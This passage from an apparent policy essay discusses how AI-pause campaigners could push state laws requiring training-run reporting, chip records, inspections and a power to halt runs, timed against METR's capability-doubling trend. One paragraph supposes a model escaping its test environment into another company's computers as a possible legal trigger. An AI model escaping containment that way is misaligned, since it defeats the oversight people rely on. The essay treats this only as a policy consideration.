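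These figures don't measure danger, and a model that can do a year's work is not necessarily 12 times as dangerous as one that can do a month's. But the faster AI improves, the more a campaign risks by waiting, because a pause that starts in 2030 would leave in use everything companies have built by then. PauseAI also expects the industry to become harder to restrain as governments put AI into defence and public services. Faster progress could also help the campaign if it causes layoffs or accidents that bring in new supporters earlier than planned.

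### What to ask for sooner

Coalition-building is still worth doing, because a window could open in 2027 as easily as in 2029. But the partners would need to agree on a bill by early 2027, before they have the numbers to pass it. Under Irreplaceable's plan, they would develop "a shared federal agenda" in 2027 and push for legislation in 2029. PauseAI thinks it could reach critical mass in two to three years, which would be 2028 or 2029.

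States can act sooner than Congress, but they are still slow compared with AI progress as METR measures it. California's safety law took effect 15 months after Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, or about four doublings on that measure. Illinois approved yearly audits in July 2026 that do not begin until January 2028, nearly five doublings later. Campaigners could ask for earlier starting dates, a small change that would matter more for AI than for most industries.

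Campaigners could also ask for rules that would make a later pause possible. A state could require companies to report large training runs before they begin, keep records of where their chips are, and admit inspectors. It could also give an official the power to stop a run after a serious accident. These rules would give inspectors and auditors a reason to defend the system. If a disaster happened, officials could use a power they already had instead of starting to draft a bill.

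Deciding what should trigger that power is difficult. A limit based on computing power soon goes out of date, as PauseAI's GPT-4 threshold has. A limit based on test results depends on tests that METR says are struggling to keep up with new models. An event is easier to recognize, such as a model getting out of its test environment and into another company's computers. But companies would have a reason to hide such events unless the law protected employees who reported them.

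Students could do much of this work. Many universities are a short bus ride from a state capital, and the Parkland pupils showed that a few dozen visitors can influence legislators at the right moment.

Campaigners may stop once a modest demand is met, as most did after the partial test ban. A law on reporting and inspection could give them a reason to return by setting a date by which the regulator must publicly recommend for or against a pause. Campaigning for this law now could lead to some unnecessary paperwork for companies if progress is as slow as Naam expects, but waiting until 2029 would miss most of the period in which a pause could make a difference if METR's trend holds.
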